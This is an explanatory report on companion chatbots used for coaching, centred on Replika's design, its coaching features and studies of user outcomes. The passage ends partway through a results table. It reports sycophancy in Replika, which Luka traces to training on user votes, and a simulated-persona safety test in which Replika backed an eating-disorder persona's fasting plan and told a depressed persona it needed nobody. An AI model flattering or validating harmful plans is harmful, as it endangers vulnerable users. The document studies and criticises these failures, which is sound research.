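# Companion chatbots that coach users: design, effects on learning, and safety

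## What a coaching companion is and how its effects are studied

A companion chatbot is a conversational program designed for an ongoing personal relationship with the user, as a friend, mentor or partner. Two well-known examples are Replika, which launched in 2017, and Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, describe such products as apps that supply "synthetic interaction partners". Most now run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can reply fluently on almost any subject. A chatbot sold as a companion can therefore also help a shy user plan a phone call, or ask each evening whether the user took a planned walk.

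Coaching is guidance that aims to change a user's abilities or behaviour through exercises, goals, practice, feedback or advice. A coaching companion offers this guidance within a relationship, on the assumption that people will keep practising with something they like. There is some support for this assumption. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) note in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* that many mental health apps struggle to keep their users, while companions attract far more use than other conversational systems. But attachment to a companion may also keep a user coming back after the practice has stopped helping.

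### Assistants, therapy apps and tutors

Coaching companions overlap with three other kinds of product. A general assistant such as ChatGPT is a tool for tasks and information, and any bond a user forms with it is a by-product. A therapy app aims to relieve a mental health problem using techniques from a psychological treatment, often cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. A coaching companion may borrow the exercises without treating anything. A tutor teaches a subject, usually one in which it can check the answers, whereas a coaching companion may help with problems that have no answer key, such as a quarrel with a parent.

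These definitions sort products by purpose, but users only partly follow those purposes. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (Ta, Griffith and colleagues, 2020) found four kinds of support in what Replika users wrote about the app: companionship, emotional support, and two that a coach supplies, information and appraisal (help in judging oneself or one's situation).

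*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the overlap. The study surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom had used their chatbot for at least a month and for more than three hours a week. Participants ranked 16 roles by how they treated the chatbot, with 16 as the highest rank. The mean ranks for seven of the roles were as follows.

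| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Tutor | 12.3 | 8.8 |
| Health coach | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

The top-ranked roles reflect each product's branding, with ChatGPT users putting assistant first and Replika users putting friend first. Advisor came third for ChatGPT and second for Replika, so advice is common to both. ChatGPT users ranked advisor, tutor and health coach higher than Replika users did, which suggests that studying only companion apps would miss much of the coaching. The ranks are relative and do not show how many hours anyone spent being advised.

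Interviews with 15 users of each chatbot gave a similar picture. Fourteen of the Replika users mainly sought companionship, and 13 of the ChatGPT users mainly sought productivity. Yet about half of the Replika group also used the app for practical things such as writing or language practice, and about a third of the ChatGPT group confided in it or used it as a counsellor. One woman of 40, who had largely stopped going out because of a visible disability, had set up a full coaching companion for herself. She kept two Replikas, a "friend" for emotional connection and a "mentor" for her personal goals, and had used Replika to write a plan for leaving the house that included texting it if she needed help. Manoli and colleagues recruited only heavy users, so their study largely misses people who tried these products and gave up. Both products have also kept changing through updates.

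### How many people use AI this way

The broadest recent figures come from the polling company Gallup, which worked with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital to survey more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. The news site 404 Media reported the results in November (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

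Neither of the last two figures measures how many people have a coaching companion, since people can ask an assistant for advice without any bond or want company without advice. From these figures alone, the group who did both could be anywhere from about 1% to 33% of the sample. Definitions also affect the totals greatly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) cite reports of companion use as high as 70% among American teenagers, and a gap that wide probably reflects different questions as well as different populations.

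### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a 19-year-old named Mina wants to leave her engineering course and dreads telling her father. For two weeks she rehearses the conversation with a companion chatbot, which plays her father and then comments on what she wrote. What would count as success?

A user may enjoy her sessions with a coaching companion, which researchers can measure by her ratings and, roughly, by her return visits. She may also feel better, which they measure with questionnaires on mood, anxiety or loneliness. If she says she has learned something, that is self-reported learning. For example, a participant in the survey by Maples and colleagues said, "I have learned with Replika to be more empathetic and human."

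Showing that Mina has learned a new skill takes more evidence, because someone has to see her do something she could not do before. A researcher might record her talking with an actor who raises objections she has not rehearsed, once before the two weeks and once after. Raters who do not know which recording came first would then score whether she states her decision plainly and listens to the reply.

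The four can come apart. Mina may love the sessions because the simulated father gives way at her second sentence. Chatbots have a known weakness here, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with or flatter users when they need correcting. She would feel calmer, report in good faith that she had become more assertive, and fold when her real father raised his voice. A tougher rehearsal might leave her irritated and better prepared. Relief could even make the talk less likely, if discomfort was what had been pushing her towards it. (Whether the talk goes well is a further matter, since that depends on her father too.)

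Published work does not always distinguish self-reported learning from observed skill. Manoli and colleagues write that chatbot use led to "tangible real-world outcomes", among them improved social skills. This may well be true, but their evidence is what users told them in interviews, not observation of the users' skills.

### Stimulation and displacement

Mina's friends might worry instead that they will see less of her. According to the displacement hypothesis, chatbot use replaces contact with people, while according to the rival stimulation hypothesis, it increases or improves that contact. Both hypotheses are older than today's chatbots. *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2007) compared them for teenagers, asking whether communicating online added to time with existing friends and improved those friendships, or took time away and weakened them. *Social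 media use and social connectedness among adolescents in the United Kingdom* explains that displacement originally meant both that hours online replaced hours with other people and that weak ties replaced strong ones.

A chatbot can stimulate offline contact only indirectly, because there is no person at the other end to meet. A teenager messaging a friend in 2007 could end up meeting that friend, whereas Mina rehearses with the chatbot, gains some confidence, and only then speaks to her father.

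AI can now also displace human contact in another way. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, point out that a person who takes a question to an AI assistant loses contact with whoever they would otherwise have asked. Mina, for example, might have called an aunt. A coaching companion could therefore bring her closer to her father and further from her aunt in the same week, and a single score for overall social contact would not show either change.

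The effect may also differ between people. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* contrasts a compensation view, in which people with few social resources can make up for this online, with an enhancement view, in which people who already have plenty benefit more easily from online support. If the two groups changed in opposite directions, the average across all users could be near zero.

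### What surveys miss and trials add

The obvious way to study these effects is to ask users. When Maples and colleagues surveyed Replika users, roughly three times as many said the chatbot stimulated their human relationships as said it displaced them, though most reported neither. But to answer accurately, users would have to know what their social life would have been without the chatbot, which they can't observe. A survey of current users also leaves out those who quit, perhaps because the chatbot didn't help them or made things worse.

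Comparing users with non-users brings in another problem, which a little arithmetic makes plain:

observed gap = effect of the chatbot + gap that would have existed anyway

A survey comparing chatbot users with non-users can't separate the chatbot's effect from differences that would exist without it. In an invented example, users average 50 on a loneliness scale where higher means lonelier, and non-users average 44, a gap of 6 points. If the same users would have averaged 53 without the chatbot, it lowered their loneliness by 3 points, and the gap would have been 9 points without it (6 = −3 + 9). The survey would measure only the 6-point gap. Gallup faced this problem when it found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Its researchers wrote, as Gault quotes them, that they could not determine whether loneliness had led people to AI or AI use had shaped their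 social lives.

Following the same people over time helps show whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. But when they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, and the reverse link was not significant.

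In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. Sustained social use was associated with lower well-being, mainly through less in-person contact. This is consistent with chatbot use displacing time with people, but a house move or break-up during the year could also have reduced a person's social contact and increased their chatbot use. In addition, 63% of the original sample was missing from the follow-up.

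In a randomized controlled trial, researchers address pre-existing differences between groups by assigning people to conditions at random. The groups then start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If they differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the condition is the likely cause. Dropout can make the groups differ again, particularly when one loses more people than the other.

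The result still depends on what the control group did. If Mina's group rehearses with a companion and the other group does nothing, a difference might come from the chatbot, from two weeks of thinking about the problem, or from expecting to improve. Researchers can isolate the effect of the coaching by giving the control group the same companion without the exercises, or the effect of the companionship by giving it the same exercises in a program with no personality. Comparing the chatbot with a person is a harder test. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from UBC Psychology, describes a trial with first-year university students in which a chatbot appeared to ease negative mood but did less to ease loneliness than texting with another person. The chatbot would have looked better if the researchers had measured only mood or left out the comparison with a stranger.

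Trials that give people a chatbot can only study new adopters, a further limit that Zhao and colleagues point out. Their own trial, run between May and July 2026, instead took AI assistants away from 625 established ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. One group abstained for 14 days. The control group abstained for one day, rather than not at all, so that both groups had agreed to give something up. This makes it harder for participants to guess which answers the researchers hope for, and it should even out dropout.

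Loneliness fell slightly more in the 14-day group than in the control group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. However, dropout was uneven, with 86% of the 14-day group completing the final survey of the two weeks, compared with 74% of the controls. The trial supports displacement for everyday use of an assistant, but it doesn't show what giving up a companion would do.

### Framing, anthropomorphism and dependence

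Two people can experience the same program differently if one is told it is a caring friend and the other that it is a text generator. Framing is how a company or researcher presents a system to users, including its name, role, claims and stated motives. Priming is a narrower technique, in which an experimenter tells people something before an interaction to shape what they expect from it.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to a machine. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, 27.7% of Replika users believed that some AI was already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. One ChatGPT user doubted that the chatbot was alive but would still hesitate to delete the app, because it would feel like "killing it". Designers can encourage such reactions with relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a bond through simulated emotion, self-disclosure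 and signs of personal interest, for example.

The difference in belief may not be due to Replika's design. Replika and ChatGPT differ in how they are described, how they behave and who chooses to use them, and the Replika users also scored higher on a general tendency to see human qualities in robots. Separating the effects of description and behavior requires experiments that change one while keeping the other the same.

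Emotional dependence is a felt need for the chatbot that persists when use brings little benefit or causes harm. Heavy use alone does not qualify. The woman who could text her Replika while she was out may have relied on it heavily and left the house more often as a result. Some kinds of reliance are also not emotional. A 32-year-old ChatGPT user told Manoli and colleagues that she first used it for academic work and then came to rely on it for everything, until she felt "lazy" and unable to think on her own. Mina would be emotionally dependent if, after the talk with her father, she still felt that she had to consult the chatbot before every call home, long after the rehearsals had stopped being useful. Counting her messages would not be enough to distinguish this from diligent practice.

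## Replika: how a companion app coaches

Replika grew out of a chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda made in memory of her close friend Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015. Kuyda, a Russian-born journalist who had moved into technology, ran Luka, a start-up whose main product was a chatbot that recommended restaurants. She collected the text messages Mazurenko had exchanged with her and with willing friends and relatives, and fed them into a machine learning system to create the memorial chatbot. People who had known him told it how much they missed him. Every's *Artificial Intimacy* reports that Kuyda looked through the conversations and found they had shared intimate stories and feelings with it.

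In an early 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, Kuyda recalled testing a simple banking assistant in small Russian towns. One woman, who worked in a glass factory, cried and said that nobody talked to her that way. Kuyda concluded that even a crude program could matter a great deal to people if its makers understood their feelings.

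Luka released Replika to the public in November 2017. Its present chief executive, Dmytro Klochko (2026), writes in *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life* that two million people joined in the first two months. The app was at first a general-purpose friend, and the emphasis on coaching came partly from its users. Kuyda explained on Product Hunt's *Replika* page that more than four million people had tried the app, and that thousands of them had written to say it helped them deal with anxiety. Luka began to advertise coping skills.

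By early 2023 Luka had moved away from mental wellness advertising to avoid attracting emotionally vulnerable people, Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution. Romance had become a large part of the app, and she estimated that 40% of users wanted a romantic partner. Luka had just restricted erotic role-play. Yet in April 2024 Replika's App Store page still advertised help with goals such as "positive thinking, stress management, socializing and finding love".

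Luka rebuilt the app in 2026. According to the fact sheet on Replika's website as of 27 July 2026, version 2.0 is the app's first full rebuild, with a new memory system and real-time video calls. The company also reports more than 42 million users there. Most of them are probably no longer active, because *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) cites an outside estimate of about 542,000 monthly users.

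The coaching has changed as well. Luka's App Store description of June 2026 no longer mentions mood tracking or the choice of a mentor. Luka now promises unprompted suggestions, such as getting back in touch with a friend or taking a walk, and follow-ups on the user's plans, using context from other apps the user connects. As Luka describes it, the current product prompts people more than it teaches them. Klochko writes that Luka wants to help people flourish in real life, "Not become a better version of yourself". That is an odd aim for a coach, since clients usually want to get better at something.

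### How Replika produced a reply in 2020 and 2021

Kuyda says the first versions of Replika were about 90% scripts and retrieval and only 10% generative AI. A retrieval system takes a stock of phrases that people have approved in advance, ranks them by how well they fit the user's message and sends the best one. It never sends a sentence that nobody has checked, but it can't respond to much detail. A generative model composes a new reply word by word, so it can respond to a detail the user has just mentioned, such as a sister's wedding, but it can also write something a psychologist would reject.

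The generative part grew quickly. In 2020 Replika joined OpenAI's trial of a service that let other companies use GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models. Replika engineer Denis Fedorenko explains the method in a set of slides from 2021, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"). GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so the engineers gave it a line introducing a dialogue between two people, followed by the messages so far and a label for the next speaker. They used the continuation as the reply. Fedorenko rated the results as excellent, but Replika had to pay for the service, comply with OpenAI's terms and do without direct access to the model for experiments.

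His team then built a replacement from GPT-2, an older model that anyone could download. They trained it further on Twitter conversations, and then on the replies from GPT-3 that Replika users had given a thumbs up. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. It had to handle 200 requests a second and write ten candidate replies for each. Fedorenko reports that the new model surpassed GPT-3 in quality, measured by the share of its replies that users upvoted.

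Luka supplemented this model with a good deal of human-written material. Maples and colleagues describe the system as it was in late 2021, when they surveyed student users. Replika used question trees, which are branching sets of prepared questions, to ask users about their lives, preferences and memories. Clinical psychologists from the University of California, Berkeley, had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges. These grew into a library of 10,000 phrases, which Luka developed further together with the generative model. If a user steered the conversation that way, Replika could follow the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, listening and asking open-ended questions. If a user mentioned certain keywords about depression, suicidal thoughts or abuse, Replika immediately referred them to a crisis line.

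If a student had told Replika in 2021 that she had failed an exam and felt useless, any crisis keyword in her message would have brought up a hotline. Without one, a script written by the psychologists might have begun by asking what went through her mind when she saw the mark. If no script applied, the generative model would have written several candidate replies, and she would have seen one of them. Of these three responses, only the script followed a plan for the rest of the conversation.

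It is not entirely clear which model the students in that survey were using. Maples and colleagues write that Replika had co-trained its model with GPT-3 and GPT-4, but GPT-4 did not come out until 2023. Fedorenko's slides also suggest that Replika had switched to its own GPT-2 model by about the time of the survey, so many of the students were probably talking to a much smaller model than "GPT3-enabled" in the study's title implies.

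The proportions have since reversed. Kuyda said that generative models made up 90% of the product by early 2023. On a help page that was current in September 2026, Replika says it combines its own large language models, other companies' models and scripted dialogue, but it doesn't name the models or give the share of each. In an undated safety post written after ChatGPT appeared, the company describes software that classifies every message from the user or the model as safe, unsafe, romantic, insulting or related to self-harm. For self-harm, the system retrieves a scripted response instead of letting the model write one.

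### The coaching features one by one

Replika has had a section called Coaching, and Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that clinical psychologists from Berkeley and elsewhere had helped build its wellness activities. The fullest description of any exercises is in Luka's safety post. A "Get Help" button above the text box opened nine options, including panic attacks, sleeplessness and negative thoughts. Most started a script, designed with the help of cognitive behavioural therapists, that guided the user step by step through calming down and talking about the feeling. The same scripts opened when the software detected one of these subjects in the chat. The crisis option instead showed a hotline number and a warning that Replika was not designed for such situations.

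These exercises are meant to help users through short periods of distress. A user who calms down with the script may or may not be able to do so without it a month later.

Replika's 2024 App Store description included mood tracking. Luka also asked users partway through a session how the conversation made them feel, and they could answer happy, neutral or sad. Kuyda's larger ambition was to measure human happiness and train the models to increase it. A "happy" answer in the middle of a chat records relief, which is much narrower than human happiness, and it can't show whether the user has learned anything.

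Replika keeps a diary of notes about its user, which the user can read. One student told Maples and colleagues that the diary, together with a daily reflection and Replika's questions, showed "where I'm struggling and how I can work on those things". The diary resembles a coach's summary of a session, though the quality of its notes is limited by how well the model interprets the chat. Replika's paid Ultra subscription now includes a related feature that sends daily self-reflection messages based on the user's conversations.

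Replika's coaching can build up over time only if the app remembers earlier conversations, so that it can, for example, ask about a plan the user made two days before. Vodafone's *Replika* guide for parents explains that users can edit or delete the facts stored about them in a Memory tab. Ultra subscribers can also save memories and see which ones Replika uses. Forgetfulness was a common complaint, and one otherwise enthusiastic App Store reviewer wrote that the companion forgot even things they had just discussed.

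Users also rate individual replies with a thumbs up or down. Replika tells them that votes and reactions teach the companion how to communicate with them and which topics interest them. The company also uses the votes to train the shared language model. This can be a problem in coaching, because users are training their own coach. If Mina, the student rehearsing a hard conversation, downvotes her simulated father whenever he holds out and upvotes him whenever he gives way, he may become pleasant to practise with but unlike her real father.

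In 2024, users could choose Replika's role: friend, romantic partner or mentor. Kuyda had said the year before that any such role was acceptable if it brought the same long-term emotional benefit. Mentor is the role closest to coach, but the label alone doesn't make the replies more demanding.

### What users pay for, and what the app rewards

Ordinary text chat is free, so anyone can ask Replika for advice. The first paid plan, Pro, adds the romantic partner status, voice messages and what an August 2026 Replika help page calls premium activities. Ultra includes all of this and adds replies that take more account of context. Luka has also sold packs of messages that get better answers. *Introducing Advanced AI mode* announced a larger model, with dozens of billions of parameters and a longer memory, which subscribers could switch on for a limited number of messages before buying more. Paying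 users could therefore get a more capable adviser as well as any extra exercises.

In April 2024 the App Store listed Replika subscriptions at $7.99 or $14.99 a month and $49.99 or $69.99 a year. Luka publishes no current prices outside the app, according to *Replika AI pricing 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI. The post relays users' reports that Pro costs about $19.99 a month or $69.99 a year.

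Replika's rewards work much like those in a mobile game. Hwb's *Replika*, a guide for families from the Welsh government's education service, describes two currencies, coins and gems. Users earn coins by logging in each day and completing tasks called Quests. They mostly buy gems with real money, but can also earn some from Quests and, if they are Pro subscribers, from daily logins. They can spend both currencies on clothes, furnishings and personality traits for the companion. Users also collect experience points and move up through levels, and higher levels give Pro subscribers daily coins, bonus gems and extra features.

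When Replika introduced Quests, the tasks included exploring Coaching and Diaries, dressing up the companion and brightening its room. A user who opens a coaching exercise earns the same kind of reward as one who redecorates. This may well help a beginner form the habit of practising. But Luka and Hwb describe rewards only for activity inside the app, not for the phone call or walk that the exercise was meant to lead to. The rewards also bring people back on days when they have nothing to practise, so frequent use of Replika is poor evidence that its coaching works.

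### The separate life coach

Luka has also tried selling the coaching on its own. Rita Popova, chief product officer of Replika and of Luka's dating simulator Blush, announced an AI life coach, which she did not name, at a summit held by the news site Axios. Global Dating Insights' *Replika’s CPO Talks AI Companions & Life Coaching* reports that she said the company had to be careful not to optimize for engagement and that it aimed to make people feel better rather than keep them in the app.

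The product was Tomo, released for the iPhone in January 2024. An animated guide led users through programmes for personal growth and well-being in a 3D setting. Inside Telecom's *Can AI Repair the Human Mind?* lists guided meditation, yoga, affirmation classes, talk therapy and coaching from clinical specialists. In a 30 January press report reposted by the blog Tecknowloggy (2024), Kuyda said that whatever users told Tomo would stay "private between them and their coach". The reporter noted that the company had not supplied the full privacy policy.

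Tomo fitted Kuyda's argument from a year earlier that language learning, dating and mental wellness each almost needed its own product, and that Replika could not serve every purpose. In November 2024 Luka's App Store page still offered "Tomo: Mindful AI Life Coach" beside Replika and Blush. The company's July 2026 fact sheet covers only Replika, and it is unclear whether Luka has withdrawn Tomo. Meanwhile, suggestions about friends, hobbies and exercise have become a selling point of Replika itself.

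### Does Replika correct its users?

A coach has to be able to tell a client that a plan is bad, but Luka has conceded that its training method works against this. In the safety post, the company explains that people upvote replies that agree with them, so the model may learn to favor likable replies over accurate ones and agree too much. It might even agree with a user who typed "I'm not good enough". As a partial remedy, staff wrote a few hundred sample answers on difficult subjects such as racism and abuse, and trained the model on them to make it more assertive. Luka judged that this worked reasonably well in short exchanges. Hwb, in its guide, warns families that replikas "will only ever agree with the user".

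Juneja and Lomidze used simulated users to test how Replika responds to people at risk. They created nine personas: one man and one woman for each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and an eating disorder), plus one man from the incel community, an online subculture of men who resent women for their own lack of relationships. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the personas. A second program scored each message before it went to Replika and had it rewritten if it strayed from the character or the scenario.

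Companion apps can behave differently with a new account, so the first phase was for getting acquainted. It consisted of 40 dialogues, apparently for each account, on topics such as childhood, work and hobbies. Each dialogue was a single message and its reply. In the second phase, each persona went through nine risky scenarios of about 15 turns each. The two phases produced 1,674 pairs of messages and replies.

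The researchers classified emotions with GoEmotions, a Google model that estimates how likely a text is to express each of 28 emotion categories, and labeled each reply with the most likely category. The label was curiosity for 39.8% of Replika's replies and caring for 20.7%. Disapproval and disappointment were nearly absent.

But a reply can correct someone without sounding disapproving. "What would your doctor think of that?" would probably count as curiosity. The study's data support this, since curiosity was the leading emotion in 69.6% of the replies that steered the persona away from a subject. A second analysis, in which GPT-5 labelled what each reply did, is more informative. It classed 90.9% as supporting or mirroring the persona, 4.4% as neutral, 3.3% as redirecting and 1.4% as refusing or setting a boundary. So Hwb's "only ever" is slightly too strong.

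The researchers compared GPT-5's labels with their own for 100 pairs and found that 84% matched. This is limited evidence that GPT-5's labels are accurate, because most replies were supportive and a program that labelled every reply supportive would have matched about as often. Still, if the sample was typical, about three-quarters of all replies would be supportive or mirroring even if every mismatch was a reply that GPT-5 had wrongly labelled supportive.

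Users often need support, so the study also used GPT-5 to rate whether each reply was harmful in its context. It rated 15.2% of replies as harmful, though the rate varied widely between scenarios. It rated none as harmful in the four scenarios written for the anxious personas. When one of these personas panicked over a small error in a report, Replika suggested slow breaths, as a sensible coach might. GPT-5 also found no harmful replies when a depressed persona voiced active suicidal thoughts.

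The results were far worse when a persona with an eating disorder planned an extreme workout to make up for eating, with 62.5% of replies harmful. Another asked for help eating nothing the next day, and Replika answered, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." When depressed personas wanted to withdraw from other people, 46.9% of replies were harmful, including one that told the persona it needed nobody else.

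One possible explanation is that Luka had prepared for crises that software can recognize, while these requests looked like ordinary goals. People who vow to skip meals often use the language of discipline and self-improvement, and a large part of coaching is encouraging people to stick to their goals. If an app can't distinguish a good goal from a dangerous one, it may do more damage the better it motivates people. Juneja and Lomidze also ran the test on Character.ai, with two characters chosen for being neutral, and 35.7% of replies were harmful.

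Simulated users limit what these figures can show. Language models drafted the personas, and one clinical psychologist chose among the drafts. The researchers picked Gemini to play the users partly because it seldom broke off a risky conversation, and the program that checked its messages steered it back to the scenario whenever it drifted. Real people change the subject, make jokes, get bored and ring a friend. They may also hint at a problem that a persona states outright. Because no real person received the replies, the study can't show whether a harmful one would have changed what anyone did.

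The scenarios were also deliberately dangerous, so the 15.2% figure doesn't show how often Replika gives harmful replies in everyday use. The researchers tested paid accounts set to boyfriend or girlfriend, not friend or mentor, apparently before the 2026 rebuild, since they cite Replika's website as of October 2025. A direct test of the coaching would present the current app with ordinary goals and a few that a good coach would talk the user out of.

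## The Stanford studies: what Replika users say they learned

Bethanie Maples, a graduate student in education, led two Stanford University studies of what users said they got out of Replika. One was a set of interviews with 27 users, carried out with David Markowitz and the education professor Roy Pea. The other was a survey of 1,006 students.

Replika's administrators emailed the interview invitations. The 15 men and 12 women who took part had used the app for more than a month and were unpaid. Maples asked each of them 15 questions in a single call, and they then filled in questionnaires about loneliness, social support and daily stress. On the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard set of 20 questions, 81% scored as lonely, and 60% said they felt rejected by society or by other people. The 2023 write-up does not date the interviews, but it describes Replika as it was in 2020 and 2021, when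 the app moved from GPT-3 to Luka's own smaller model.

Few of the 27 participants had come for coaching. Five (about 19%) wanted to change something in themselves, and one participant was "looking for a life coach or something". Far more (85%) mentioned changes in their circumstances, and 33% mentioned loneliness. Yet 24 (89%) said that Replika had helped them learn, and 21 (78%) used it as a mirror, to look at themselves from outside. The researchers suggested that people might download Replika for entertainment and end up learning from it.

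An older survey also found that few people tried Replika to improve themselves. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, Ta-Johnson, Boatfield and colleagues (2022) analysed the reasons users gave in 2019 for trying the app. Of 59 respondents, 46% mentioned general interest, four (7%) mentioned self-improvement, and none said they had come for information or advice.

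### What counted as learning

The interviewers defined learning broadly. Fifteen people described intellectual or cognitive learning, and 14 described learning from using Replika as a mirror, with some people in both groups. One participant began "analyzing myself" because of the questions Replika asked. A woman said she was learning how people use words with each other and with the app. Some users rehearsed conversations or calmed down with Replika before talking to someone, and one man found it easier afterwards to discuss his views. Another participant noticed a wish to talk about themselves, "just like the people I hated", and felt afterwards that they understood people better.

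The woman interested in words gained some knowledge, the people rehearsing conversations gained practice, and the last participant gained an insight that might or might not change the next conversation. Counting such different achievements as learning makes the definition so broad that almost any reflective person interviewed at length would probably qualify as a learner. The study's figures are also inconsistent. One passage puts the share who used Replika for learning at 93% instead of 89%, and two passages give different numbers of men and women who learned nothing. The differences amount to a person or so, but in a group of 27 each person represents almost four percentage points.

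Some users have made claims that an outsider could check. In *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, which drew on app reviews and on a survey of 66 users in spring 2019, several reviewers said they used Replika to practise English. A 48-year-old woman in the survey said she was now less anxious and could drive in town traffic, which she had not dared to do before. A woman of 57 wrote that people who did not know she had a Replika "could see the change in me". This is as close as any of these studies comes to an outside observer, and the observers' opinion still reaches the researchers through the user. (The 66 respondents match those of Ta-Johnson and colleagues exactly in age, sex, marital status, race and country, so the two papers almost certainly report on the same people and do not count as separate evidence.)

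### The mirror and the extended mind

Interviewees used Replika as a mirror in different ways. Of those interviewed, 56% believed they could teach Replika their personality or transfer their mind to it. One man gave it false information about himself to see how it would react. When he realised that it was collecting what he said, he deleted it and started again with the truth. Others described Replika as an interactive diary or a way of talking to themselves.

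The researchers explained this with an idea from philosophy. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include objects outside the skull. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, much as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook functions as his memory, and that his belief about the address is partly in the notebook.

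According to the Stanford researchers, Replika users train the app on their memories by telling it about their lives. They then talk to this reflection of their own personality as if it were "someone" else, whose quirks and weaknesses they can notice more easily than their own. The researchers called this a cognitive mirror and considered their results a "robust demonstration" of the extended mind theory.

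That goes too far. The interviews show that people found it natural to describe Replika as a mirror, but Clark and Chalmers's claim is about the part an object plays in someone's thinking, and a person's choice of metaphor can't settle that. Replika is also a poor match for Otto's notebook, which holds only what Otto wrote in it and which he trusts completely. Replika's words came from psychologists' scripts and from a model trained on strangers' Twitter conversations and other users' votes. What a user saw as a reflection therefore came partly from other people, and it may have been flattering because the training on votes favoured agreeable replies.

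A simpler explanation for much of what the interviewees said is that writing answers to Replika's questions about their day or their choices made them think. A paper diary with a printed question on each page might do as much. The study didn't compare Replika with a diary like this, so it can't show how much the conversation, the personality or the sense of a mirror added.

The researchers also offered an explanation that would be easier to test. They cited research that found human tutors help by keeping learners focused, motivating them and giving immediate feedback. They argued that Replika might do the same for someone thinking about their own life, and might do it better if the user thought it was intelligent.

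### Did beliefs matter more than motives?

The interviewees described Replika in four ways: as something inanimate such as software (24%), as an intelligence (25%), as a person (38%) and as a reflection of themselves (13%). The researchers wrote that the outcomes users reported were "tightly connected" with what they believed Replika to be. They concluded that users' motives were not the main driver of what they learned.

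The figures give little support to the idea that believing Replika is a friend or a mirror helps people learn. Of the 15 people who held either belief, 12 (80%) reported learning. But 24 of all 27 participants reported learning, so if both counts use the same definition, all 12 of the others learned something, and people with the supposedly helpful beliefs were slightly less likely to report learning. Because only three participants did not report learning, neither belief nor motive can predict much.

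The evidence supports the claim better for users' relationships with other people. Participants with a deep emotional bond to Replika, particularly those who saw it as a friend or lover rather than as part of themselves, tended to report that it displaced human contact. Those who came for intellectual stimulation often reported that their human relationships had improved. However, seeking intellectual stimulation is a motive, so motives may have mattered after all.

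Motives are also hard to measure by asking users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a different team's survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main motive, but slightly more than half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". More than 80% of the chat sessions that 244 of the users donated revolved around emotional and social support. If people's stated motives differ this much from how they use chatbots, a weak link between those motives and outcomes is unsurprising.

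Even a strong link between belief and outcome would not show whether either caused the other. Someone who thinks of Replika as a mirror may ask it more searching questions and learn more as a result. Or a user may first learn something from a conversation about a quarrel, and then start to call the app a mirror. Introspective people may also both learn more from any conversation and be more likely to use metaphors of the self. Maples interviewed each person once, after at least a month of use, and recorded both the belief and the outcome from that interview, so the data don't show which came first.

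These beliefs were not very stable. During the call, 52% of the interviewees changed the gender of the pronoun they used for Replika at least once. In the later survey, only 14% of the students held a single belief about what Replika was. About 90% thought it was human-like, 81% considered it an intelligence and 62% called it software, so many must have believed all three. Researchers have to give people a belief to test whether it changes their experience, as a team at MIT later did.

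### The survey of 1,006 students

Maples and colleagues ran the survey in late 2021. They again recruited by email from a list of Replika users, and again required more than a month's use. The participants were students aged 18 or over, and about three-quarters lived in the United States. The survey took 40 to 60 minutes, and those who finished it received a $20 gift card, which may have attracted some people who were less keen on the app than the unpaid interviewees. On a standard scale, 90% were lonely and 43% were severely or very severely lonely, but 90% also felt they had medium to high social support.

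The students answered 13 optional open-ended questions about their lives, their beliefs about Replika and its effects on them. The researchers then sorted the answers into four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the student described | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replika as a friend who was always available, did not judge or was good to talk to | 49.8% |
| 2 | Something like therapy | 18.1% |
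| 3 | Positive changes in actions, thinking or way of being | 23.6% |
| 4 | Replika had stopped a suicide attempt | 3.0% |

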